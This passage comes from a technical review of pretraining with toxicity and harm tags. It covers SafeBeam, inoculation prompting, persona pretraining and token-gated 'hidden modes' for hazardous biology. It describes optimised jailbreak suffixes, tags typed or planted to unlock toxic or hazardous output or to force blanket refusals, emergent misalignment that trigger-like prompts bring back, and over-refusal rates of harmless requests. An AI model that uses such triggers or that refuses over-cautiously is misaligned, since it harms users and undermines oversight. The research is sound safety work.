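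Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only at instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining. The attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with 8% for the full recipe. They conclude that the tags have to be present in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues similarly found, in small models, that adding tags late reduced toxicity less than adding them from the start.

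However, this comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the model with late tags was pretrained without the rewritten text, refusals or moral lessons. It is fairer to compare its 30% attack success rate with the ordinary model's 38.8%. If the researchers used SafeBeam for the 30% result, as seems likely, late tags and SafeBeam together lowered attack success by about a quarter, whereas SafeBeam lowered it by nearly two thirds in the model with the full recipe. Tags from pretraining seem to give SafeBeam a better signal, but some of the difference may come from the refusal dialogues, which make safe continuations more likely even without SafeBeam.

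The effect of the full method on usefulness is also uncertain. The benchmark averages cover the changes to the data but not the tags. On 300 harmless requests that look harmful, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one, but Maini and colleagues do not report SafeBeam's results on those requests. Elsewhere, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals.

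### Starting the tags earlier or later

Five of the same researchers addressed some of these gaps in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text until the safety data was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model (100%) trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting points led to the lowest attack success rates. Ordinary sampling here means choosing at random among the ten most likely next tokens.

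| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For the optimised jailbreak, the researchers used an algorithm that searches for tokens to append to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". They ran it for 500 steps on each model. With SafeBeam, starting the tags early in pretraining had worked best in every other test, but models that started later were much more robust to this attack. The researchers found this surprising and do not explain it. The result shows that performance on plain requests is not enough to judge the tag.

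The researchers propose that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that a model strengthens this link throughout training. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first, because safety data seen before then might teach it shallow rules.

An earlier start also means more safety data. The models that started the recipe 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining trained on it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. The researchers argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. The argument is good when applied to ordinary sampling, where an intermediate amount was best. It is weaker for SafeBeam, where the model with the most tagged text usually did best, as it would if only quantity mattered.

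The researchers also looked for signs of the tag inside the models. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell safe web pages from harmful ones using the activations at each page's last token. They trained it on 500 pages of each kind and repeated this five times.

The probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had trained with tags from the start. In models trained on the rewritten text and refusals without tags, an earlier start improved the separation only slightly. This difference is the clearest evidence that the tag has an effect that doesn't depend on SafeBeam. The pattern was similar in the first and thirteenth layers, but the separation was better in the last layer.

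This result is less surprising given how a language model predicts the harm tag. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. To predict the tag well, it must arrange those activations so that a weighted sum separates harmful from safe text, and a linear probe looks for exactly such a sum. The probes' labels for harmful pages also came from the same kind of safety score as the tags. The probes show that the model learned to detect what the tag marks, but not that it became better at understanding harmful text in other ways or that it would use this knowledge without SafeBeam.

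With SafeBeam, models with earlier tags refused harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, slightly more often, but their answers were more often helpful when they did comply. With ordinary sampling, an earlier start made the models slightly more willing to comply with harmless requests. The extra refusals therefore seem to come from combining tags with SafeBeam, not from the safety data alone.

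In these tests, the researchers also counted outputs in which the model produced the harm tag itself. A developer could stop the output when the tag appears and show a standard refusal instead. If a model tagged its own harmful text as often as the training data did, it would be more likely than not to produce a tag within 14 tokens. This would take no more compute than ordinary sampling, though users could see the first few words of a harmful answer unless the developer held back the text.

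### Marked text in larger models

Other researchers have had limited means to repeat these experiments exactly. In October 2025, Maini and colleagues' project page offered the datasets and safety classifier but listed the models and training code as still to come. Two later studies use related markers in different ways.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a "quarantine" token that goes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Misaligned training text appears only under this token, which is meant to teach the model what such text contains while limiting the bad behavior to when the token is present. One token covers a whole conversation, like a tag in front of a document, whereas the harm tag is repeated within the harmful text.

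Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, further pretrained five assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a corpus of hazardous biology texts. They put a token directly before the more dangerous sentences, which made up about 40% of the corpus. Unlike Maini and colleagues, they left the token out of the loss, so the models could learn what follows the token but not when to expect it. The token's probability therefore can't serve as a detector, and SafeBeam would not work.

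The researchers instead used a second stage, fine-tuning, to teach the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. For comparison, they trained other models on the same refusals but not the tagged answers.

The tagged answers made the refusals more selective. When asked open-ended questions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with tagged answers refused 88% of hazardous biology questions and 30% of ordinary virology questions. The model trained only to refuse turned down 95% and 48%. In multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, biology and virology, the model trained with tagged answers scored 74.2% and the refusal-only model scored 47.9%, compared with 79.7% before either kind of training.

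Lee and colleagues then varied the share of tagged answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%, across 24 fine-tuning runs. Models that had kept more hazardous knowledge under the token were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. Because the researchers set this share themselves, the result is stronger evidence that exposure helps than a comparison of different corpora would be.

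The benefit may be smaller for toxicity, because an insult in a forum post is usually obvious from the text itself. A virology question can look harmless until someone works out what the answer would contain, so a model needs the dangerous knowledge to decide whether to refuse.

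## What does the model write when no tag is given?

Most people who use a language model will never type a toxicity tag, so they get the model's default output. Prabhumoye and colleagues' written tag lowered toxicity by only about 8% when the prompt didn't include it, compared with 61% when it did. Simple probability theory predicts what a model trained on tagged text should write by default, and helps explain why the reduction without the tag was so small.

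### The mixture behind an untagged prompt

Write c for the prompt, y for the continuation, k for a kind of text (such as toxic or clean) and ∅ for the absence of a tag. A model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would continue an untagged prompt like this:

p(y | c, ∅) = Σ p(y | c, k) p(k | c, ∅)

This is the sum over kinds of text that Castillo and colleagues use, with the missing tag added. Bayes' rule breaks down its second factor, the model's guess at the kind of text:

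p(k | c, ∅) ∝ p(c | k) p(k | ∅)

Here p(k | ∅) is the share of kind k in the untagged part of the corpus, and p(c | k) measures how well the prompt fits that kind. So the model draws on a mixture of everything it saw without a tag, and the prompt shifts this mixture towards the kinds of text it resembles. (The formula assumes that the developers chose at random which documents of each kind to tag.)

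What the model writes without a tag depends heavily on which text the developers left untagged. Korbak and colleagues left out the tags on a random 1% of sentences, so those sentences would be about as toxic as the whole corpus. The formula therefore predicts that their model, given no tag and prevented from writing one, would be about as toxic as an ordinary model. If it were free to write tags, it would usually start with one, and nearly always the bad one, because only about 5% of sentences had the good token. The researchers avoided both problems by starting every sample with the good token.

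Prabhumoye and colleagues' scheme should have done better, because only 0.64% of its untagged text was toxic. In their corpus, 4.14% of the samples were toxic, 34.59% were clean, and the other 61.27% had scores between 0.1 and 0.5. They added the written label to 90% of the toxic samples and 90% of the clean ones. This left 65.14% of the corpus untagged. The untagged toxic samples made up 0.414% of the corpus, and 0.414 / 65.14 is 0.64%.

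| What gets a tag | Corpus left untagged | Toxic share of untagged text | Clean share of untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 4.14% | 34.6% |
| 90% of toxic, 90% of clean (written label) | 65.1% | 0.64% | 5.3% |
| 90% of toxic, 50% of clean (number) | 79.0% | 0.52% | 21.9% |
| All toxic, no clean | 95.9% | 0% | 36.1% |
| All toxic and middling, no clean | 34.6% | 0% | 100% |

The written label reduces the toxic share by 85%. In the earlier illustration, "idiot" followed "Only an" 30% of the time in toxic documents and 0.1% of the time elsewhere. A model trained on this corpus without tags would write the insult about 1.3% of the time, while one trained with the written label should write it about 0.3% of the time when given no tag.

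### Why the measured gain was so small

An 85% fall in the toxic share doesn't imply an equal fall in toxic output. Filtering removed all samples that scored 0.5 or more, yet toxicity probability fell by only 17%. Much of the remaining toxicity probably came from samples with moderate scores. Each sample was 2,000 tokens long, so one with a moderate overall score could contain several openly abusive sentences, while the test scored continuations of at most 20 tokens.

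A fairer prediction is therefore that the written label would achieve 85% of the reduction that filtering did, which is a reduction of about 15%. The measured reduction was 8%, roughly half of that. The gap was smaller in the largest model, where the prediction would be 17% and the measured reduction was 13%.

Part of the gap may come from tagging the clean text. With 90% of the clean samples tagged, middling text made up 94% of the untagged text, compared with 61% of the whole corpus. If toxic, middling and clean samples had average scores of 0.65, 0.2 and 0.05, the whole corpus would average 0.17 and the untagged part 0.19. The untagged text would then be slightly more toxic on average, even without most of the worst samples. The numeric tag left half of the clean samples untagged and lowered default toxicity by 11%, which fits this explanation. But the support is weak, because nearly all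 of the numeric tag's advantage over the written label came from the smallest models.

The prompt also affects how likely the model is to write toxic text. In the illustration, "idiot" is 300 times as likely after "Only an" in toxic text as in other text. For the model with the written label, that word should raise the probability that it is continuing a toxic document from 0.64% to 66%. For a model trained without tags, the probability should rise from 4.14% to 93%. The scheme divides the odds of toxic text by about seven whatever the prompt is, but a single insult can raise them by more than that. In theory, filtering doesn't have this weakness, because a kind of text with a share of zero keeps a probability of zero however well it fits the prompt.

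Toxicity probability also hides improvements on difficult prompts, because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If the risk per continuation fell from 30% to 6%, the chance of at least one toxic continuation would fall only from nearly 100% to 79%.

Finally, the model may not have learned what a missing tag means. The formula treats ∅ as a signal like any other, but in the training text it was only the absence of a few words at the start of a long sample. The same weights also learned from the tagged toxic text, and nothing forces the model to use that knowledge only when the tag is present. Testing a model on prompts with no toxic words would help separate this explanation from the effect of the prompt, since the formula predicts its largest proportional gains on those prompts.

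### Weak guesses from short prompts

The formula also assumes that the model is good at inferring the kind of text from the prompt. Higuchi and colleagues showed that training with tags can damage this ability. In their experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with detailed tags failed to complete very short untagged prompts, although their average loss was normal. The model trained with three tags completed only 7% of sequences grammatically from five tokens, but 88% from ten. The model trained with all five tags reached 74% from ten tokens, compared with 83% for a model trained without tags.

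To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the grammar's five choices from the models' activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five codes, but did somewhat better than chance on the model trained without codes. After 50 to 100 tokens, most of the difference was gone.

A model trained with codes gets less practice at inferring the grammar, but Higuchi and colleagues argue that it also gets better at continuing text once it has identified the grammar. That skill can help when the prompt is long enough to make the grammar easy to identify. With 25-token prompts, the model trained with one code completed 88% of sequences correctly, compared with 82% for the model trained without codes.

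A developer who watched only the loss would miss all of this. Higuchi and colleagues calculated the loss separately at several positions in the text, and even then the four models' losses differed by no more than 0.0005.

It is unclear whether this weakness would raise or lower toxicity. If a model learns little from a short prompt, it might stay close to the starting proportions, which under Prabhumoye and colleagues' scheme contain almost no toxic text. An insulting opening would then have less effect than the formula predicts. The measured gain was small, so this probably did not help much, if it happened at all. In the grammar experiment, the model failed by producing ungrammatical text, which isn't a safe fallback either.

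The two experiments also handled missing tags differently. Higuchi and colleagues put mask tokens in the empty places, so the input always showed when the codes were missing. But the untagged half was chosen at random, so a missing code gave no information about the grammar. In the toxicity experiment, a missing tag was informative, but no token marked it.

### Tagging only the toxic text

The formula suggests tagging all the toxic text and none of the clean text. Generation without a tag would then draw on the same text as a filtered model, but the model could still learn from the toxic samples. Maini and colleagues apply their harm tag only to harmful text, and SafeBeam uses that tag without adding anything to the prompt.

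The expected gain for ordinary sampling is modest. At a cutoff of 0.5, the best plausible result is the 17% that filtering achieved. A developer could do better by tagging everything that scored above 0.1 and leaving only the cleanest third of the corpus untagged. A prompt with no tag should then have much the same effect as the non-toxic tag had in the original experiment. Text with middling scores would need its own tag. Otherwise, the toxic tag would mostly mark harmless text, as Korbak and colleagues' bad token did.

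The drawback is that a toxic prompt without a tag would be unlike anything in the training text. The formula gives no useful answer if the prompt has zero probability in every kind of untagged text, so the output depends on how the model generalises. It might continue an insult with more insults, because such sentences always continued that way in its training text. The toxic samples that Prabhumoye and colleagues left untagged may have helped on such prompts, but by the mixture argument those samples also taught the model to produce toxic text without a tag. Training a model with every toxic sample tagged would show which effect is larger.

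### Adding the tag for the user

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a hidden non-toxic tag before every prompt, so the model generates with a tag even when the user gives none. This uses only a few tokens per prompt. However, anyone who runs released weights can leave the tag out, and even on the company's servers, a user's prompt may contain words that resemble the toxic tag.

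A permanent tag can also affect the model's abilities. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before the questions in several tests, without giving any worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with 4chan's. A non-toxic tag might similarly help or hurt, depending on what else the text with that tag has in common. If the cleanest text is mostly medical abstracts and product descriptions, the tag will lead the model to copy their style as well as their politeness.

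For an assistant, the tag would naturally go in the chat format, the fixed sequence of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Every conversation would then contain the tag, and post-training could teach the model to answer with it present.

Persona pretraining provides some evidence about this idea. Its developers put a special assistant token before each first-person reflection in the pretraining text so that they could use the same token later in the chat format. In a preliminary post about 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues reported that using the same token in both stages was essential. Persona pretraining then lowered the attack success rate by about 60%, but it gave no benefit when they used a different token and ordinary post-training data.

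The full paper revises this conclusion. Minder and colleagues varied the token and the post-training data separately and found that matching the token alone had little effect. The improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies resembled the reflections from pretraining. Putting a toxicity tag in the chat format may therefore not be enough if the post-training replies look nothing like the text that followed the tag in pretraining.

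Minder and colleagues also replaced the assistant token with an ordinary word after post-training. Refusals broke down in every model, including those without persona pretraining, while the models' choices in moral dilemmas barely changed. So a behavior that depends on the chat format can disappear when someone changes the format, which is easy to do with a model whose weights are public.

### Ending on text without tags

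Another approach is to use tags for most of pretraining and then stop, as Gao and colleagues did with web addresses. For the last tenth of training, they kept the same learning-rate schedule but used new documents without addresses. At 1.6 billion parameters, this method reduced the training data needed by a third. Compared with standard models trained on the same amount of text, it raised the benchmark average by 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 point at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 points at both 3 and 8 billion.

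Without the final phase, scores on bare prompts fell by very different amounts. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2, but PIQA, a test of practical reasoning, fell only from 74.3 to 72.9, so a developer who ran only PIQA might hardly notice the damage. Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout training also repaired most of the damage, giving a benchmark average of 56.4, compared with 56.7 for the final phase. A final phase of 20% did as well as one of 10%, and 30% did slightly worse.

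Wikipedia's address still produced low toxicity after the model had trained on 16 billion tokens without addresses. A final phase of training without tags can therefore restore normal use while keeping the tags effective.

A final training phase like Gao and colleagues' shouldn't make default generation clean, because it used ordinary web pages, including toxic ones. The last phase would have to use only clean text. The closest evidence comes from Gehman and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 further on very clean documents. This halved its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts without tags. The reduction is far larger than any that Prabhumoye and colleagues got from training with tags when the prompts had none, although the models and corpora were different.

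That GPT-2 model had no tags in its training text, so the experiment shows only that a clean final phase works without them. Tagging toxic text earlier in training could help the model separate it from ordinary text, which might leave less toxic behavior for the final phase to suppress. Neither study tested tags and a clean final phase together.

A default that a model learns last may also be easy to lose. Minder and colleagues trained their finished assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, and the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data kept the rate near 2%. For toxicity, a developer could mix some clean, untagged text into any later training, though the experiment tested refusals, not toxicity.

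### A model that supplies its own tags

Castillo and colleagues avoid the missing-tag problem by having the model fill in its own tags. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, reads tags through a separate 27-layer encoder. A decoder of the same depth reads the text and predicts the next token. The decoder can use what the encoder computes, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder.

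The model trained on 54 billion tokens of educational web pages, repeated nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues divided the text into segments of about 256 tokens and, from a set of 844 features, labelled each segment with some it contained and some it lacked. They also cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. At those points, the earlier text gave little information about what came next, so the features were more useful for prediction. In a smaller version of the model, this shuffling made steering about 12% stronger.

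When nobody sets the feature tags, the model uses tags it predicts from the text so far. After each segment, it estimates which features the next one will have. The program then marks a random number of the most likely features, up to 48, as present and some of the least likely as absent, and passes both lists to the encoder.

Castillo and colleagues prove that a model relying on its own guesses about the features has the same lower limit on its loss as an ordinary model, because the guesses contain no information that wasn't already in the text. Let Y be the next segment, C the text before it, F the segment's true features and H uncertainty. The total loss on the segment can't go below H(Y | C) for either of these models, but it can fall to H(Y | C, F) for a model given the true features. In default use, then, the model returns to the ordinary mixture of text. A toxic prompt would lead it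 to predict toxic features and then write text to match.

Without steering, Mancelle-3B expressed the chosen concepts about as strongly as the ordinary models did, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2 when a language model judged its replies. It scored 1.33 for fluency and following instructions, a little below the 1.44 of the Pythia-2.8B model that Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned for comparison. It also scored lower than that model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (35.0% against 38.6%), which the researchers attribute to the repeated training data.

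Steering took effect only when it replaced most of the model's own guesses. Halfway between those guesses and the chosen features, the concept score was 0.37. It rose to 1.31 when the chosen features completely replaced the guesses, while the quality score fell only to 1.19. Prompting for the concept gave concept scores of 0.45 with the fine-tuned Pythia model and 1.19 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had a quality score of 1.70. The highest concept score, 1.61, came from a version of Pythia trained further on steered conversations, so strong steering does not require special pretraining.

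The new design's main advantage was resistance to attack. Castillo and colleagues trained another model to write short additions to the prompt that would suppress a concept without ruining the reply. These additions removed 2 of the 37 concepts that Mancelle-3B had expressed clearly, 21 of 47 in the further-trained Pythia model, and 36 or 37 of nearly 40 in two ordinary assistants that had the concept in their prompts. But Mancelle-3B's features were fully fixed during these attacks. In default use the prompt influences the features, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect it to require access to the model's internals. The results therefore support fixing the non-toxic setting for every user, but provide little evidence about users who have no setting.

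The pretraining also made a difference in a smaller comparison between more closely matched models. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version with the separate input and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same documents with the same recipe. After several kinds of attack, the version with the separate input had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the ordinary model did not score above 0.83 with any steering method.

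All these tests came after post-training, so control survived it, but the post-training kept using the separate input. It covered about 1.2 million conversations, each with its own features, and in 29% of them the reply expressed a randomly chosen concept. To protect the model's default behavior, the researchers did not train it to predict the features of the first segment of those steered replies, since the concepts couldn't be predicted from the question. It is an open question whether the input would still work after ordinary post-training that left it empty, or after reinforcement learning.

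For toxicity, steering a model away from a concept matters more than steering it towards one. Castillo and colleagues found that reversing the signal for a concept suppressed it well, but describing its absence in words made it more prominent, apparently because the description activated the features it was meant to exclude. Wang and Demberg's polite preamble similarly made GPT-2 more toxic. A default tag probably shouldn't rely on the meaning of a word like "non-toxic" unless the model has learned in training what kind of text follows that word.

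### Missing examples of good behavior

Minder and colleagues, who developed persona pretraining, have a more basic objection to control tokens. In their preliminary post, they group them with filtering and rewriting as methods that mostly remove bad behavior without putting anything good in its place. In the full paper, they specify that these methods never show the model, during pretraining, how the eventual assistant should behave. That assistant still has to emerge in post-training from whatever characters the corpus contains.

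Their reflections come after part of a document and teach the model to comment on what it has just read, whereas a toxicity tag comes first and teaches the model what kind of text follows. A reflection on the forum reply about the ring road might be that the advice is useful and the insult unfair. A model trained with tags would learn that such replies occur after the toxic tag, but not how a considerate person would respond to one.

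The objection is right about a gap in default generation. An assistant must learn to answer insults calmly even when the prompt has no tag, and clean documents may contain few examples of that. Calling tags subtractive is less fair, because tagging removes nothing from the corpus.

Minder and colleagues did not compare reflections with toxicity tags on the same data. Their closest comparison was between their small persona models and SafeLM, which follows Maini and colleagues' recipe and trained on ten times as much text. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better but refused 33% of harmless requests, while the persona models refused 14% to 17%. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17% of harmless requests but resisted jailbreaks less well than before. Much of the difference in default behavior therefore came from post-training. SafeLM also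 combined tags with many other changes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tags themselves.

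## Can the tag be used to bring the toxic output back?

A model trained with toxicity tags can still write toxic text, and because it has learned to associate that text with the toxic tag, the tag may be enough to bring it out. Getting abuse from a filtered model requires finding prompts that provoke it or training the model further. Those who might try the tag are users who can type it into a prompt, customers who can fine-tune the model through a company's service, and anyone who has downloaded the weights.

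### Sampling after the toxic tag

The early studies mostly didn't test the toxic mode. Gehman and colleagues sampled only after their non-toxic token, and Prabhumoye and colleagues tested only the non-toxic tag and prompts without a tag. Korbak and colleagues did try their bad token, and later said that the models tended to write toxic text after it, though not always, because most sentences with that token were harmless. They had not systematically compared what the models could do in the two modes.

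A more precise tag would bring toxic output back more reliably. Prabhumoye and colleagues put their toxic label only before samples that scored at least 0.5, so a model that learned what the label means should write toxic text nearly every time it is given the label. A developer who wants a tag precise enough to teach the model what counts as toxic must therefore accept that it will also work well for misuse.

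Korbak and colleagues banned both tokens from the output, which stops a model from switching into the bad mode halfway through a text but has no effect on a tag in the prompt. To block a tag there, a company can change its tokenizer, the program that converts text into vocabulary items, so that it treats the typed name of a special token as ordinary characters. This doesn't work for a label written in plain English, such as "This is a toxic post". The company would have to search every prompt for that sentence and its paraphrases, which a forum moderator might type for good reasons.

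Anyone who runs released weights controls the tokenizer and the sampling program, so both protections disappear. One suggestion is to delete the bad token from the vocabulary and the weights before release. People who wanted the toxic mode would then have to rediscover the vector that stood for the token. In the smallest GPT-2, whose size Korbak and colleagues copied, that vector is 768 of the model's 124 million parameters, so deleting it removes very little of what the model learned about toxic text. A more thorough version would also block the matching direction in the model's activations. These ideas are untested, and even if they worked, an insult in the prompt could still lead the model to write more insults.

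### A user who types the tag

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of a typed tag most directly, though for dangerous biology instead of toxicity. They trained their models to answer hazardous questions after a special token and to refuse the same questions without it, then ran the finished models in four ways. The table gives the share of hazardous multiple-choice questions that each model refused.

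| How the model ran | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 86.3% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| Provider puts the token before the answer | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| User types the token in the question | 88.8% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| User types it, tokenizer splits it up | 97.3% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

When the provider supplied the token, the models answered nearly every question, and their accuracy was within three points of the original assistants'. A user who typed the same token got more refusals than before.

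The token's position probably explains the difference. In fine-tuning, it always came directly before the answer, inside the assistant's turn, where only the provider can write. A base model with toxicity tags lacks this protection because it has no turns and continues whatever text it receives. A hosted model might gain the same protection if a developer moved the toxicity tag into the assistant's turn during post-training.

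Llama 3.1-8B refused 99.2% of general-knowledge questions when the token was inserted, compared with 0.5% without it. Someone who put the token in a document the model reads could therefore make the model useless without bringing back any hazardous answers. Splitting the token into ordinary characters lowered the refusal rate to 21.8%.

Further safety training did not remove the hidden mode. Lee and colleagues gave one model another round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts. It then answered 1.3% of open-ended hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it. After the same round, a model trained only to refuse answered 0.5% correctly with the token.

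This helps a provider give approved experts fuller answers, but anyone who obtained the weights would also get the hazardous mode. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights, and say that a public release would need other defences as well.

Even in the default mode, with no token, judges found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of the main model's open-ended answers, compared with 45.0% for the original assistant. Marking the text before fine-tuning helped to reduce hazardous answers in this mode. The model answered 36.9% of the multiple-choice hazardous questions correctly when the researchers used the token only in fine-tuning, compared with 17.9% when they had also marked the earlier training text.

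### Inoculation prompting

Two groups tested a similar principle in fine-tuning in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. When the training answers show an unwanted trait, such as rudeness, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for that trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The trait should then appear less than it would after fine-tuning on the same answers without the instruction.

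Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inoculation Prompting* that the effect occurs because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Let x be a prompt, y the training answer and i the added instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p(y | x), while inoculation raises log p(y | x, i). If the model already gives the next token in the answer a probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the answers are in Spanish and the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1%, then 1 − p is 0.99. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise the probability to 90%, which would reduce 1 − p to 0.10. The model then changes less, so training can have less effect on its answers when the instruction is absent.

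A new control token can't work this way at first, because it has no meaning and so doesn't make the toxic text less surprising. The model has to learn the full toxic distribution and connect it with the token. A written label falls somewhere between an inoculation prompt and a new token. Inoculation prompting is therefore good evidence that a signal in the training text can keep a trait out of default output, but weaker evidence about tags that start without a meaning.

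Tan and colleagues ran one of their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and repeated it on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with similar results. In the repeat, they fine-tuned Qwen on 2,000 answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained three versions that differed only in the system prompt, then tested all three with a neutral prompt asking for concise answers. The table shows how often the models expressed one trait (Spanish or capital letters) without the other.

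| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model with the neutral prompt learned both traits. Each inoculation prompt suppressed the trait it named but not the other, even though the two traits never appeared separately in the training answers. A small change to the test prompt, removing the request for concise answers, lowered the 75% figure to 35%.

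The test closest to the toxic-text case is in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on 24,000 Reddit posts and replies from a forum where people argue about their opinions, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. An OpenAI moderation tool gave these replies an average harassment score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to less harassment than the simpler method of requesting good behavior only when people use the model. Prompts that demanded a very mean reply worked better than milder ones. A prompt requesting a reply that would set off a moderation tool didn't work.

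Wichers and colleagues also tested whether inoculation makes a model more likely to produce the bad trait on request. When asked for a mean Reddit reply, the inoculated model had a lower harassment score than the model fine-tuned without inoculation. But across all their experiments, which also covered coding, mathematics and restaurant reviews, two of six models became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behavior.

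Their early experiments, including those on the Reddit data, also suggested that inoculation may become less effective with more training steps. They suspect that long training overrides the model's first understanding of the prompt. If the same happens in pretraining, a written label could gradually lose its ordinary English meaning and become just a marker for whatever follows it.

### Prompts that resemble the signal

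A suppressed trait can return without the exact instruction used in training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, where the model also gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Training with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil, then removing the prompt, prevented almost all of these answers. But shorter prompts that called the model evil or malicious brought them back fairly easily. Prompts about writing code also brought some back, including one that said the model writes secure code.

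A toxicity tag might leak in the same way. If most of the text tagged as toxic comes from forums, the layout of a forum thread or a mention of moderation could act as a weak toxic tag. A developer who blocked only the tag would miss both.

Work from 2026 has tried to build a signal that leaks less, and some of it uses earlier stages of training. None of it tested this on toxic documents in pretraining. Lee and colleagues marked biology texts and also tried their method on computer security, both times starting with finished assistants. They suggest marking a corpus from the start of pretraining as a next step.

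*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested whether a new token would avoid the leaks because it has no ordinary meaning. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. This stage, between pretraining and post-training, is called midtraining. The new token was the name of a quarantine mode, and the documents described AI systems that behave badly in that mode and well everywhere else. The researchers then taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt.

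They ran the model without the token on new requests for advice and on six other tests of misaligned behavior. They also tried system prompts that put the assistant in a mode with an ordinary name. The figures are rates of misaligned answers, from 0 to 1.

| Model and system prompt | Requests for advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents, neutral prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Special documents, neutral prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
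| Special documents, "sandbox" mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Special documents, "simulation" mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Special documents, "quarantine" mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The method more than halved misalignment with a neutral prompt, but a prompt containing the ordinary word "quarantine" undid nearly all of the improvement. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the same prompts had produced almost no misaligned answers, so the words alone did not cause the problem. The model learns a new token's meaning from the text around it and apparently connects the token with ordinary words of similar meaning. A token marking toxic text would get its meaning the same way.

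The method also did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but not clearly on requests for advice. Increasing the special documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the 120-billion-parameter model worse. The researchers suggest that with many documents, the examples of bad behavior may influence the model more than the statement that it belongs in one mode. Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did better on requests for advice and about as well on the other tests.

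Documents with no mention of unsafe behavior also helped a little. In one control, the documents described AI systems that related every question to baking when in quarantine mode. Across the harmless controls, misalignment fell by an average of 9 points on advice and 13 on the other tests. So part of the benefit may come from fine-tuning on bad answers in an unusual context, regardless of what the token means.

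Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the signal in the text with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They trained one adapter to show only the bad trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned from data with both good and bad traits. They then discarded the first adapter. The deployed model has no phrase or token that ever stood for the bad trait.

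To look for accidental triggers, Riché and colleagues wrote system prompts that resembled an inoculation prompt without asking for the trait. Some negated the original prompt, some copied its sentence structure, and others shared a keyword or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, prompts of every kind could bring the bad trait back. After training with the basic adapter, none of them created a new trigger in the three experiments. More elaborate adapters preserved more of the good trait but left some triggers. The experiments were chosen because inoculation prompting was known to leave triggers in them, so the comparison exaggerates how often it leaves triggers.

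One of Riché and colleagues' nine experiments used hate speech, again in fine-tuning. A safety-trained assistant refused to write hate speech even when given an inoculation prompt to do so, so the prompt did not reduce what the model learned. The adapters did suppress the trait. Riché and colleagues also note that inoculation prompting has little effect on base models, which follow instructions poorly. A written toxicity label might have the same problem early in pretraining.

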